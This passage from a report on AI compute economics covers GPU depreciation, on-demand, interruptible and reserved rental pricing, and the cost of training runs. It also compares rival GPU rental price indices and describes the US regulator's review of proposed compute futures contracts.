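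A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the work an H100 does in an hour costs roughly $1.00 to $1.30 on a GB200, compared with $1.76 for a hyperscaler that bought H100 servers in 2025. At 40% utilization, training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which used nearly 10^27 FLOP, would have taken about 280 million GB200-hours and cost an owner $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues extrapolated that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their estimate now looks close, at least for the final training run.

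### How fast chips lose value

All of these estimates depend on how long the hardware stays valuable. In Epoch AI's model, the data center costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. The next table shows Feng and Stiller's example with different hardware lifetimes and all other assumptions unchanged.

| Life | Who uses or proposes it | Cost per busy GPU-hour, before energy |
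|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Lower end of Michael Burry's range | $4.57 |
| 3 years | Upper end of Burry's range | $3.38 |
| 4 years | Nebius, a neocloud | $2.78 |
| 5 years | Feng and Stiller; Amazon, for some equipment | $2.43 |
| 6 years | CoreWeave | $2.19 |

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life in their accounts, usually in equal yearly amounts, which is called straight-line depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers each year's expense and raises reported profit. In late 2025, Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, started a public argument about how long that life should be. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the hyperscalers generally use five or six years for their GPUs, while Burry argued that the chips would be obsolete in two or three. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation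 by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Companies also disagree with each other. CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius uses four (Bizety, *GPU Depreciation*), while Amazon went back to five years for some equipment and Meta moved to five and a half (DSHR's Blog, 2025).

The chips usually keep working for more than three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud retired its last P100s nine years after launch and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, while the chips still worked. It also corrects a widely repeated failure rate of 9% a year for the H100. That number comes from interruptions during a Meta training run, most of which did not require a new card. At a US supercomputing center, the replacement rate was 0.82% a year for H100s and 0.36% for A100s, the previous generation, though the H100 figure covers only 146 days.

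Obsolescence is the more serious threat. As Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* argues, GPUs lose value to new technology rather than to failure, so the accounts are a poor guide to what a chip is still worth. A chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work can earn, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes of the H100. DSHR's Blog cites an estimate that Bitcoin mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, while the miners' accounts assumed five years. AI chips may hold their value better, because demand for AI compute can grow along with the supply, whereas miners compete for a fixed supply of new coins, so each faster machine reduces what the old ones earn.

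Those who defend longer useful lives for chips say companies can put old chips to new uses. The investment research firm Alpine Macro argued, in Fortune's report, that better software also speeds up older processors such as the A100. Nvidia's finance chief says six-year-old A100s are still fully in use, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*, although Nvidia benefits if customers believe its chips last. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, rightly objects that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough.

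Resale prices are a better test, and so far they support the longer lives. The H100's price fell 40% in roughly three years, from an average of $30,700 in 2023 (Epoch AI) to $18,500 second-hand in March 2026 (Cao and colleagues). Six-year straight-line depreciation would have cut it by 50%, and the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed would have cut it by 62%. The V100's fall to $60 is also consistent with a six-year schedule, which would have written the 2018 chip down to zero by then. However, the resale market is thin. Cape Fear Advisors report that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

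Rental prices are the other test. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, argues that strong demand for older chips would show up in their rental prices, and those prices did rise during 2026. The venture capital firm a16z, citing Ornn's data, put rents at 9% to 143% above what a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule would imply. a16z and Ornn both have a commercial interest in AI compute, but SemiAnalysis's contract prices for the H100 also rose.

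Burry could still be right despite one year of rising rents, because a shortage raises the value of any working chip. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in an interview that a two- or three-year chip life depends on buyers being able to get as many new chips as they want, according to an unofficial online summary, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. If buyers could get all the GB200s they wanted, few would pay more for an H100 than the same work costs on a GB200. That cost is $1.00 to $1.30 an hour by the rough estimate above, about half the H100 contract price in March 2026. The other half looks like a scarcity premium, and an owner should not count on it lasting for the life of the hardware.

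Spreading a server's cost evenly over six years can misstate the cost of any one year, even if six years is the correct useful life. Zeoli argues that equal yearly charges don't reflect how a GPU earns most of its money early. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates of useful life reasonable, but objects that American accounting rules do not require them to depreciate the parts of a data center separately. Under Feng and Stiller's other assumptions, if a server loses 28% of its value each year, an hour on it costs $3.18 in the first year, $1.98 in the third and $1.35 in the fifth. Frontier labs tend to train on the newest hardware, so their largest runs use it when an hour costs the most.

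For H100s bought in 2023, a useful life of five or six years now looks like a better assumption than two or three. The assumption is riskier for servers bought in 2026, because their owners paid shortage prices and the memory bottleneck that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027 could end before those servers are two years old.

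## On-demand, interruptible and reserved rental prices

A company that buys servers to rent out takes the risk that they will stand idle and the risk that rents will fall before it recovers their cost. A rental contract divides these risks between provider and customer, which is one reason the same H100 rents at such different prices.

On-demand customers pay only for the hours they use, but the provider doesn't guarantee that a chip will be available when they want one or that the price will be the same next month. Interruptible capacity usually costs less, but the provider can take the chips back with 30 to 120 seconds' notice. A reserved contract guarantees both access and price for the whole term, but the customer pays for every hour of it.

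| Contract | What the customer gets | Who loses if the chips stand idle | Who loses if rents change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Freedom to leave, and no planned interruption | Provider | Customer if they rise, provider if they fall |
| Interruptible | A low price, for as long as the chips are spare | Provider, though these sales reduce the loss | The same as on-demand, and the customer can also lose the chips |
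| Reserved | A fixed price and guaranteed access | Customer | Customer if they fall, provider if they rise |

Feng and Stiller's example shows why a provider will accept a lower price in exchange for a commitment. Their server with eight H100s costs its owner about $119,200 a year before energy, whether or not anyone uses it. A one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour brings in almost exactly that amount. To earn as much from on-demand customers, the provider would have to rent out the whole server for 57% of the year at $3 per GPU-hour, or 77% at $2.20.

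A customer can make a similar calculation:

> break-even share of hours in use = reserved price / on-demand price

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the posted rates of 75 providers. In early November 2026, the median H100 rate was $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved, so reserving is cheaper for a customer who uses the chips more than 83% of the time. For the B300, a later Blackwell chip, the medians were $9.32 and $5.02, which lowers that threshold to 54%. The on-demand and reserved medians come from different sets of providers, so quotes from a single company would give a customer a more reliable threshold.

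A customer who reserves too much compute can try to rent out the surplus. During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them. By December, brokers suspected that some AI start-ups had committed to more compute than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

On-demand customers, by contrast, pay more as soon as rents rise. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the H100's hourly rate on Ornn's trading platform rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, 2026. That increase would add about $41 million to the cost of the 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example.

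Notice periods can also move the risk back to the owner. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX, which now includes xAI, rents compute to Anthropic and Google under deals that can be ended with 90 days' notice after an initial period. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic handing chips back in November 2026 and SpaceX cutting its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

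### What hyperscalers and neoclouds charge

The $10.08 rate in the worked example comes from *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of training an image-generating model. Across the public price lists of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as of June 9, 2026, an H100 averaged $10.08 an hour without planned interruptions and $2.87 an hour for interruptible capacity, a discount of 71.5%. *SPOTLIGHT* calls the higher rate "reserved" because the user keeps the chips throughout, but it is an on-demand rate and requires no long commitment.

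The other price in the example, $2.35, is SemiAnalysis's figure for a one-year contract in March 2026. The 4.3-fold gap between the two prices therefore reflects differences in commitment length, provider type and whether the price was posted or agreed, as well as three months of market movement.

Like other rental prices, both hyperscaler rates cover the server, power and upkeep. Storage and moving data out of the cloud usually cost extra. The interruptible rate also excludes the cost of redoing work lost in an interruption. Neither rate reflects a negotiated discount.

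At $10.08, the server in Feng and Stiller's example would earn back its yearly cost if customers rented it for 17% of the hours, so the risk of idle chips can't explain the price. The price is more likely high because many customers already keep their data and software with a hyperscaler and would find it troublesome to leave, while large customers don't pay the list price. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, write that frontier labs buy negotiated capacity "priced by the deal rather than the meter". A forecaster who used $10.08 for a frontier lab would probably overstate its costs several times over.

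Neoclouds charge much less than hyperscalers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate in a sample of 34 providers was $3.53. The June hyperscaler average was 3.7 times the first figure and 2.9 times the second. The spread is just as wide for the H200. By Sarı's count, on-demand listings in early November ran from $2.09 an hour at the small provider Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Some of that spread reflects differences in the rest of the machine, or listings with no chips available.

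Interruptible discounts also vary by provider. Sarı compared interruptible and on-demand rates for the same chip at the same company and found a typical discount of about 46% for recent GPUs, well below the 71.5% at the three hyperscalers. In a severe shortage, interruptible capacity may not be cheap. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon.

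### How training survives interruption

A training run can stop and restart because its whole state fits in a file. The developer saves this file, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. It contains the model's parameters and the training method's running totals. If the provider takes the chips back, the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. The job can resume on other chips, even in another part of the world, once the checkpoint arrives there.

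The time this takes depends on the network. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a small amount of further training. It puts the time to move a typical checkpoint at 0.58 seconds over a fast data-center link and 1,152 seconds (about 19 minutes) over an ordinary internet connection.

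*SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a developer can save by moving a job between cloud regions. Its system regularly checks which regions have interruptible chips and predicts how long they will stay available. It moves the job when the expected saving is larger than the cost of the move. If time is running short, it switches to on-demand chips to meet the deadline.

The system was tested on Amazon's cloud with three fine-tuning jobs, each on a single machine with four or eight GPUs. Each job needed about 30 hours of computing and had a deadline of 45 hours. All finished on time, and the existing systems used for comparison cost 1.25 to 3.96 times as much. The average saving over systems that stay in one region was 55%. The saving over the best single region was between 10% and 55%, but a user can't know beforehand which region will be best. Frankfurt, for example,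 worked well for one type of GPU and badly for another.

These savings include the fees for moving data, which were as much as 16% of a job's cost. Moving a 500 GB checkpoint from the United States to Europe cost about $10, and moving one from Asia to the United States cost about $40.

Much of the saving comes from being able to wait. In a simulation based on recorded availability, a job with no time to spare had to use only on-demand chips and cost $4,000 to $5,000. With twice as much time as it needed, the same job cost $420. A university group with a flexible schedule can wait, but a lab racing a competitor to release a model usually can't.

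### Why thousands of connected chips are different

The chips in a large run must exchange results at every step, so losing one can stop them all. Li and colleagues recorded the availability of 16 interruptible H100s in each of 13 Google Cloud zones and calculated how long a job that needed all 16 would run before losing one. The median was over 20 hours in the best zone they show and under one hour in the worst.

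If providers reclaimed chips independently of one another, the time between interruptions would shrink in proportion to the size of the cluster:

> time between interruptions = time for a group of 16 / number of such groups

A cluster of 10,000 H100s contains 625 groups of 16. If each group ran for 20 hours on average before losing a chip, the cluster would lose one about every two minutes. Restarting took about six minutes in the tests with a single machine, so a training run on the whole cluster would make almost no progress.

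That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since providers tend to take back many chips at around the same time. In one Google Cloud zone, 90% of the interruptions over 15 days fell within 85 hours, leaving long periods with few interruptions. But after a burst of interruptions, the run may need a whole new cluster at once.

Finding an idle cluster in another region would be much harder than moving the data there. A model with one trillion parameters has a checkpoint of about 16,000 GB, which would cost between $320 and $2,240 to send to another region at the transfer fees Li and colleagues list. That is trivial for a run costing over $100 million. But the new region would need to have 10,000 idle chips on a fast enough network.

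Interruptible chips are often spread over many machines with slow links between them. In Lai and colleagues' test system, the interruptible machines had 50-gigabit Ethernet connections, while NVLink inside each machine could carry about 70 times as much data in each direction. Some research systems let a job continue after losing a few machines, but that doesn't make up for slow links.

A lab can still use interruptible chips for parts of the work that need little communication. Lai and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many samples and learns from their scores. Each sample can be generated separately, so they moved most of the generation to interruptible H100s and kept the learning step on four H100s that the provider would not take back. This cut the total cost by a factor of 1.9 to 6.4 compared with systems that used only uninterrupted chips, although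 some of the saving came from a better choice of samples. They tested up to 64 interruptible chips, so the result does not show that this approach works at the scale of a frontier lab.

At the interruptible price of $2.87 per GPU-hour, the 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example would cost about $200 million. But no developer could count on getting 70 million GPU-hours from interruptible rentals, so this is the wrong price for forecasting who can afford a run of this size.

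### One-year contracts since October 2025

The $1.70 and $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reports for one-year H100 contracts are midpoints of ranges. Each range covers the middle half of the prices in a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and other market participants. Customers usually pay 25% in advance. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, 10,000 H100s would cost about $206 million for the year, with about $51 million due at the start.

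SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives prices from early 2023, when a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour. Prices then fell for over two years, and many analysts expected them to keep falling as the faster Blackwell chips arrived. The public history ends in April 2026, with a midpoint of $2.40. Later figures have to come from other measures, which don't track one-year contracts alone and are not strictly comparable (see "What price indices measure and why they disagree").

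| Date | H100 price per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
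| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Current hourly rate on Ornn's platform | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |
| Early November 2026 | $3.26 | Posted reserved rates, mixed terms | Sarı |

According to SemiAnalysis, demand from AI agents and open models was already growing when memory prices jumped in January 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their component costs had increased, so some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new projects, leaving fewer chips to rent. Customers whose H100 contracts were ending renewed them at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years.

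The contract price affects the cost of a run as much as many technical choices do. The worked example costs about $119 million at the October 2025 price of $1.70 and $165 million at the $2.35 price five months later, a difference of $46 million for the same computation.

By the end of November 2026, the market had reversed again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply over the preceding weeks. Parekh expects new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free up more capacity for American labs, at least in the short term. No public series yet shows how far one-year H100 contract prices have fallen, so the autumn figures may be too high for a forecast made in December 2026.

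### Why on-demand chips sold out at unchanged prices

Contract prices reflected the shortage before on-demand rates did. From October 2025 to January 2026, SemiAnalysis recorded the same on-demand price range for the H100 every month, $2.20 to $3.00. From February to April it recorded no on-demand price, only that capacity had sold out.

Providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and let the number of rented chips vary. They cut the price if too many chips stand idle, and raise it once they are confident the chips will stay busy at a higher price. Posted rates can therefore stay flat for months and then jump. SemiAnalysis argues that while rates are flat, the share of chips in use is a better guide to demand than the price.

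The flat price also led customers to keep on-demand chips they could have done without for a while, because anyone who gave one up in February 2026 might not have got another. Providers could now ask for longer contracts and larger advance payments, and some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Even 64 H100s were hard to find, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had none left.

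A posted rate is therefore useful to a forecaster only with evidence that chips are available at that rate. At $2.20 to $3.00, the worked example costs $154 million to $211 million, but in March 2026 nobody could have bought the hours on demand. Availability was still limited in early November, when Sarı could confirm stock for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. The true shares may be higher, since some providers don't publish their stock.

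### What a long commitment is worth

In late 2026 the market data company Silicon Data put a 12-month contract for the B200 at 7% below its index of current rates, and a 24-month contract at 17% below. Most of the bigger discount for 24 months probably reflects an expectation that rental prices will fall, rather than a reward for loyalty.

If the current B200 rental rate is set to 100, a two-year contract at 83 per year costs 166. A one-year contract costs 93, which leaves 73 for the second year. Ignoring interest, the implied price of the second year is therefore 27% below today's rate. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026) calls this kind of figure an implied forward rate. If rents fall faster than that, a customer with a two-year contract will pay more than one who renews every year.

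A 7% discount also does little to offset the risk of paying for idle chips. If on-demand chips are available at the index rate, the 12-month contract is cheaper only for a customer who uses the chips more than 93% of the time.

The discount for longer contracts is much steeper for whole data centers. Cape Fear Advisors compared contracts by the yearly price of a megawatt of computing capacity. CoreWeave charged about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, and IREN, another neocloud, charged over $20 million on recent three-year contracts. Three sets of five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips per megawatt, so the hourly price per chip is roughly $9.50 for the short contracts, $4.75 for three years and $2.30 to $4.45 for five. The conversion is rough because the contracts cover different chips.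 Companies also signed them at different times, so an old contract may be cheap only because it predates the shortage.

Contracts of four or five years are mostly for frontier labs. A typical one covers 50 or 100 megawatts (about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s), according to SemiAnalysis. The neocloud can use the lab's promise to pay as security for a loan, which lowers its costs. Sometimes a hyperscaler with a better credit rating signs the contract instead, takes a share of the revenue and passes the compute on to the lab.

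In a shortage, a long contract can cost more than the current rental rate at signing. SiliconANGLE reported that when Silicon Data first published its curve of contract prices in April 2026, it found some companies paying extra to secure chips for the future. A contract at 10% above today's rate saves money if rates over its term average 15% above today's, and it guarantees chips that might otherwise be unavailable.

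A fixed price can also become expensive if prices fall. After SpaceX's price cut in November 2026, a customer who had fixed the old Blackwell rate of $15.50 for a year would be paying about 40% more than a new customer at $11.

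## What price indices measure and why they disagree

A few companies now regularly publish indices of AI chip rental prices. An index condenses many prices into one number. In early December 2026, four public readings for the same chip, Nvidia's B200, ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. A B200 peaks at about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilization the 10^26 FLOP training run in the worked example needs about 31 million B200-hours. Renting them would cost $204 million at the lowest reading and $275 million at the highest.

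The publishers collect different kinds of price from different sellers and combine them in different ways, so their indices can differ by 35% even if none of them made a mistake.

### The four main indices

The start-up Ornn bases its index on completed rentals, so an advertised price that nobody accepts has no effect on it. Ornn describes it as the first compute index to use only completed deals, or "printed transactions" (Chowdhry, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). According to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* (2026), the index reached Bloomberg's financial terminals in April 2026, after running for six months.

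Ornn also runs a marketplace that matches buyers and sellers of compute. Its co-founder Wayne Nelms told theCUBE, a technology interview programme, that the company focuses on neoclouds and AI labs that are short of capital. Prices in such a marketplace are real, but OpenAI and Google are not its typical customers.

Silicon Data launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, which it said drew on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, adjusted for differences between machines (Silicon Data, 2025). Prices listed on a platform are not necessarily prices that anyone paid. AIM Research's *Silicon Data’s Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable* describes the original index as covering hyperscalers, neoclouds and private providers together. The company now lists separate H100 figures for neoclouds and hyperscalers, according to its product page *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. The separation matters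 because hyperscalers' list prices are several times higher than neoclouds'.

The trading firms DRW and Jump led Silicon Data's first funding round, and Bank of America and Citi have since invested. Firms like these could later trade contracts whose payouts depend on the index. That is a reason to want an outside audit of the method, though it isn't evidence of anything improper.

SemiAnalysis publishes more of its method. Every hour it reduces each provider's prices to one figure, then averages these figures, giving hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It favours sources whose prices move with the market over those with fixed list prices. It includes results from its contract surveys only for the H100, so its B200 index consists entirely of prices collected online.

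The H100 version was $2.80 in March 2026. An average weighted towards hyperscalers could hardly be that low if it included their on-demand list prices, which were around $10 that June. The hyperscaler inputs are more likely to be interruptible prices, which do move with the market.

S&P Global's commodity-price service, Platts, announced its own figures on December 1, 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) lists 16 daily assessments covering four chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300). Each chip has on-demand and interruptible prices, both given in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Because Platts reports the two contract types separately, users don't have to guess how much of each went into an average. The token prices help estimate the cost of serving customers, but not the cost of a training run.

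| Publisher | Prices that go in | What stays out | What else the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed short-term rentals | Advertised prices, private long-term deals | A marketplace for compute, and data |
| Silicon Data, neocloud series | Rental prices from neoclouds | Hyperscalers' prices | Detailed price data, forward price curves, estimates of resale value, chip performance tests |
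| SemiAnalysis | Prices collected online, plus contract surveys for the H100 | Static list prices, and contract surveys for other chips | Full price histories, research |
| Platts | On-demand and interruptible rentals, assessed separately | Reserved contracts | Price data and a weekly market report |

SemiAnalysis also helps AI labs find neocloud capacity to rent, which gives it access to prices that websites don't show. So all four publishers earn money from the market they measure, though in different ways.

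### How an average can rise when no price does

Suppose four providers rent out B200s and an index takes the simple average of whatever is on offer. The prices below are invented.

| Provider | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | Sold out |
| B | $5 | Sold out |
| C | $7 | $7 |
| D | $8 | $8 |
| Average of what is on offer | $6.00 | $7.50 |

The index has risen 25% even though no provider has changed its price, because the two cheapest providers ran out of chips and dropped out of the average.

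Switching to completed rentals wouldn't remove the effect. If customers rented equally from all four providers on Monday, they paid an average of $6. On Friday, new customers can rent only from C and D, so the average price of that day's rentals is $7.50.

A publisher can avoid the jump by comparing only the providers present on both days. C and D charge the same as before, so this index stays at $6. But the cheapest B200 a new customer can rent now costs $7, 75% more than on Monday, while a customer who already rents from A still pays $4. The rising index is closer to the new customer's experience, and the flat index is closer to the existing customer's.

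SemiAnalysis designs its index to resist such jumps. When a provider stops reporting, its last price stays in the average for a limited time. If an input moves implausibly far in one step, the system rejects it. New survey results enter gradually. These rules filter out errors and the effects of small sellers entering or leaving, but they can also delay the index's response to a real change, such as a sudden jump in posted rates.

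Such an index can stay almost flat during a shortage, as happened in early 2026. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's H100 index fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the midpoint of its one-year contract prices rose 38% and on-demand chips sold out.

Over a longer period, the same index overstates how much cheaper compute became. Between early 2024 and March 2026, it fell 52% from $5.78, while the midpoint for one-year contracts fell only 16%, from $2.80 to $2.35. The index started at about twice the contract price and ended 19% above it. Much of its fall therefore reflects short-term prices coming down towards contract prices, and that can happen only once. A forecaster who extended the index's trend would expect smaller developers to afford a given training run much sooner than one who extended the trend in contract prices.

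### Four causes of disagreement

The date of a reading can matter more than the method. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who writes about technology markets, reported that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. At that pace, about 14% a week, two readings less than three weeks apart would differ by as much as the December figures do. Prices were falling in late November 2026, so comparisons between readings, even from the same month, are unreliable without exact dates.

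The mix of providers has at least as large an effect. CCIR, a small index publisher, sorts on-demand prices into three tiers. In April 2026 its median for the B200 was $8.60 at three hyperscale providers, $6.59 at five providers of dedicated clusters and $3.77 at four marketplaces. The chip and the type of contract are the same in all three tiers, so most of the 2.3-fold gap must come from who is selling and what comes with the chip. CCIR regards the tiers as three different products. The medians are rough because each tier has so few providers, but CCIR's H100 prices show a similar gap, from $6.52 down to $2.69.

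Weighting alone can produce a spread like December's. Using CCIR's three medians, an index that leaves out the hyperscale tier and weights the other two tiers equally gives $5.18. An index that gives the hyperscale tier half the weight and the others a quarter each gives $6.89, which is 33% higher.

Contract type is the third cause. An index that mixes interruptible and on-demand prices will be lower than one that uses on-demand prices alone, and it will change whenever the mix changes. Platts' separate assessments should make this effect easier to measure, but none of them covers contracts that last months or years.

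Indices also differ in whether they track the prices sellers ask or the prices buyers pay. In EconoTimes' October comparison, the median advertised H100 rate was 29% above an index of neocloud transactions. Some of that gap may again come from provider mix, because the two samples contain different companies. CF Benchmarks (2026) publishes the full rules for its H100 index, which makes the figure easy to check, but the index uses on-demand asking prices, collected directly from neoclouds' computer systems.

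Paid prices are sometimes higher than advertised ones. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis's B200 index was at $3.68, while Ornn's transaction prices reached $4.95. Prices were rising so fast that part of the difference may come from comparing different days. But the difference is also consistent with a shortage, in which chips at advertised rates sell out and later buyers pay more elsewhere. Forecasters therefore can't estimate paid prices by taking a fixed percentage off advertised ones.

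Some indices also combine different chips. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes a Chinese index that converts chips including the H100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and the RTX 4090 gaming card into H100 equivalents. Its prices are in yuan and include value-added tax. Any such conversion is difficult because the relative prices of chips change even when their performance does not. On Ornn's figures, a B200 cost 14% more than an H200 in early March 2026 and 57% more six weeks later.

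We can't fully separate the four causes in the December readings using the headline numbers alone. To do that, every index would have to cover the same day, contract type and providers. But the spring figures suggest that a 35% disagreement is ordinary, and that either provider mix or timing alone could explain all of it.

### What the US regulator asked

These differences became a regulatory matter when exchanges proposed trading futures contracts based on the indices. Futures are a type of derivative in which two parties agree now on a price for a later month. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees such markets in the United States, published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* on August 21, 2026.

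The request tentatively identifies four obstacles. First, compute markets are fragmented. Second, prices are set mainly in private deals, so there is little record of past or present prices. Third, dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market or favour some customers. Fourth, units of compute are not interchangeable, because the price depends on the provider, the region and the structure of the contract. An H100 in a 10,000-chip cluster can't be replaced by a standalone H100 in another country, whereas one barrel of a given grade of oil can replace another.

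The last obstacle also affects the definition of the commodity. The contract could be for an hour on a particular chip or, as the CFTC suggests, for a quantity of text generated by a language model.

American law allows an exchange to list only futures that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For cash-settled futures, this depends on the index that determines the payment. The CFTC's guidance calls for a reliable, public and timely price from a market with enough trading. The request asks whether any existing compute price meets that standard, and what the commission should do if none does.

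Posted prices worry the regulator because a provider could profit by manipulating them. If an index averages the hourly rates posted by 20 providers with equal weight, a provider with no free chips could raise its rate by $4 for a day without losing a customer, and the index would rise by 20 cents. If that provider held 50,000 futures contracts, each for a month of one GPU's time (about 730 hours), it would gain $7.3 million.

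An index of completed rentals is harder to move in this way, because somebody has to pay the higher price. But a large provider could still rent out its cheap capacity on a different marketplace, or withhold capacity while the index collects prices. The CFTC asks for protections against both tactics. It also asks whether a futures market would change how providers set posted rates or structure private contracts. If it did, trading could alter the prices the index is supposed to measure.

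The law firm Sidley, in *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), interprets the CFTC's questions as a sign that the commission is prepared to follow up with regulatory action. The comment period closed on October 20. Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) reports more than 100 responses.

### What futures could reveal

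Two large exchange groups plan to offer futures based on compute price indices. Intercontinental Exchange announced futures based on Ornn's index in May 2026. CME Group announced futures on H100 and B200 rentals in August, with trading to start on October 5. Each CME contract represents a month's rent for one GPU and settles in cash against Silicon Data's indices (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). When the contract expires, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index.

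The exchanges argue for futures mainly as a way to manage risk. Suppose an AI developer expects to rent 10,000 H100s for three months next year. It buys 30,000 contracts at $3 an hour. If the index averages $4 in those months, the developer receives about $22 million, which covers the rise in its rent. A data center owner can sell futures to protect itself against falling rents. Lenders could use them too, since many loans to neoclouds are secured by GPUs.

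Futures protect a developer only to the extent that the index moves with the price the developer pays. If its provider raises the rent by $1.50 while the index rises by $1, the futures cover two-thirds of the increase. The price a frontier lab pays under a private five-year contract may be only weakly related to the index.

A futures market would give forecasters a public price for compute in each coming month. Traders can store a commodity such as oil, so a high futures price leads them to buy now and hold the stock, which keeps present and future prices linked. Compute, which the CFTC compares to electricity, is lost if it isn't used. Futures prices for next summer would therefore depend mainly on the supply and demand traders expect then, plus some payment for bearing the risk. At present, forward prices for compute come from quotes for contracts of different lengths.

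In *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (July 2026), which the CFTC quotes several times, Federico Bandi argues more broadly that futures would let financial markets "aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". Compute sits between the companies that build data centers and those that train and run models, so its price reflects the cost of chips and energy as well as how valuable AI applications are and how widely people adopt them.

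Bandi also estimates that the compute installed at the end of 2025 provides services with a gross value of $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. Even for this total, the upper estimate is three times the lower one.

The argument is sound only if the market has many informed traders and the index is representative. A futures price based on a small sample would accurately forecast prices only in that sample. If a few neoclouds had excess capacity to sell next June, the futures price might fall even though the frontier labs were paying more than ever.

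The CFTC has so far delayed the contracts. On September 21 it extended its review of CME's proposal by 45 days, to November 9, citing "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new market. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had already questioned the long review, given that Kalshi, a prediction market, offered a similar product.

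In November, the US regulator delayed approval of the futures a second time. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the new extension will last at least 60 days, so trading could begin no sooner than early 2027. As in August, the reported concerns were poor price transparency and the risk that a few suppliers could manipulate the market.

### Whose prices the indices track

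The public indices mostly track what a start-up, a university group or an ordinary company pays for a modest number of chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis's H100 index covers somewhat more of the market because it includes contract surveys. These prices are relevant to forecasts about smaller developers, provided that chips are actually available and the date and contract type of each price are known.

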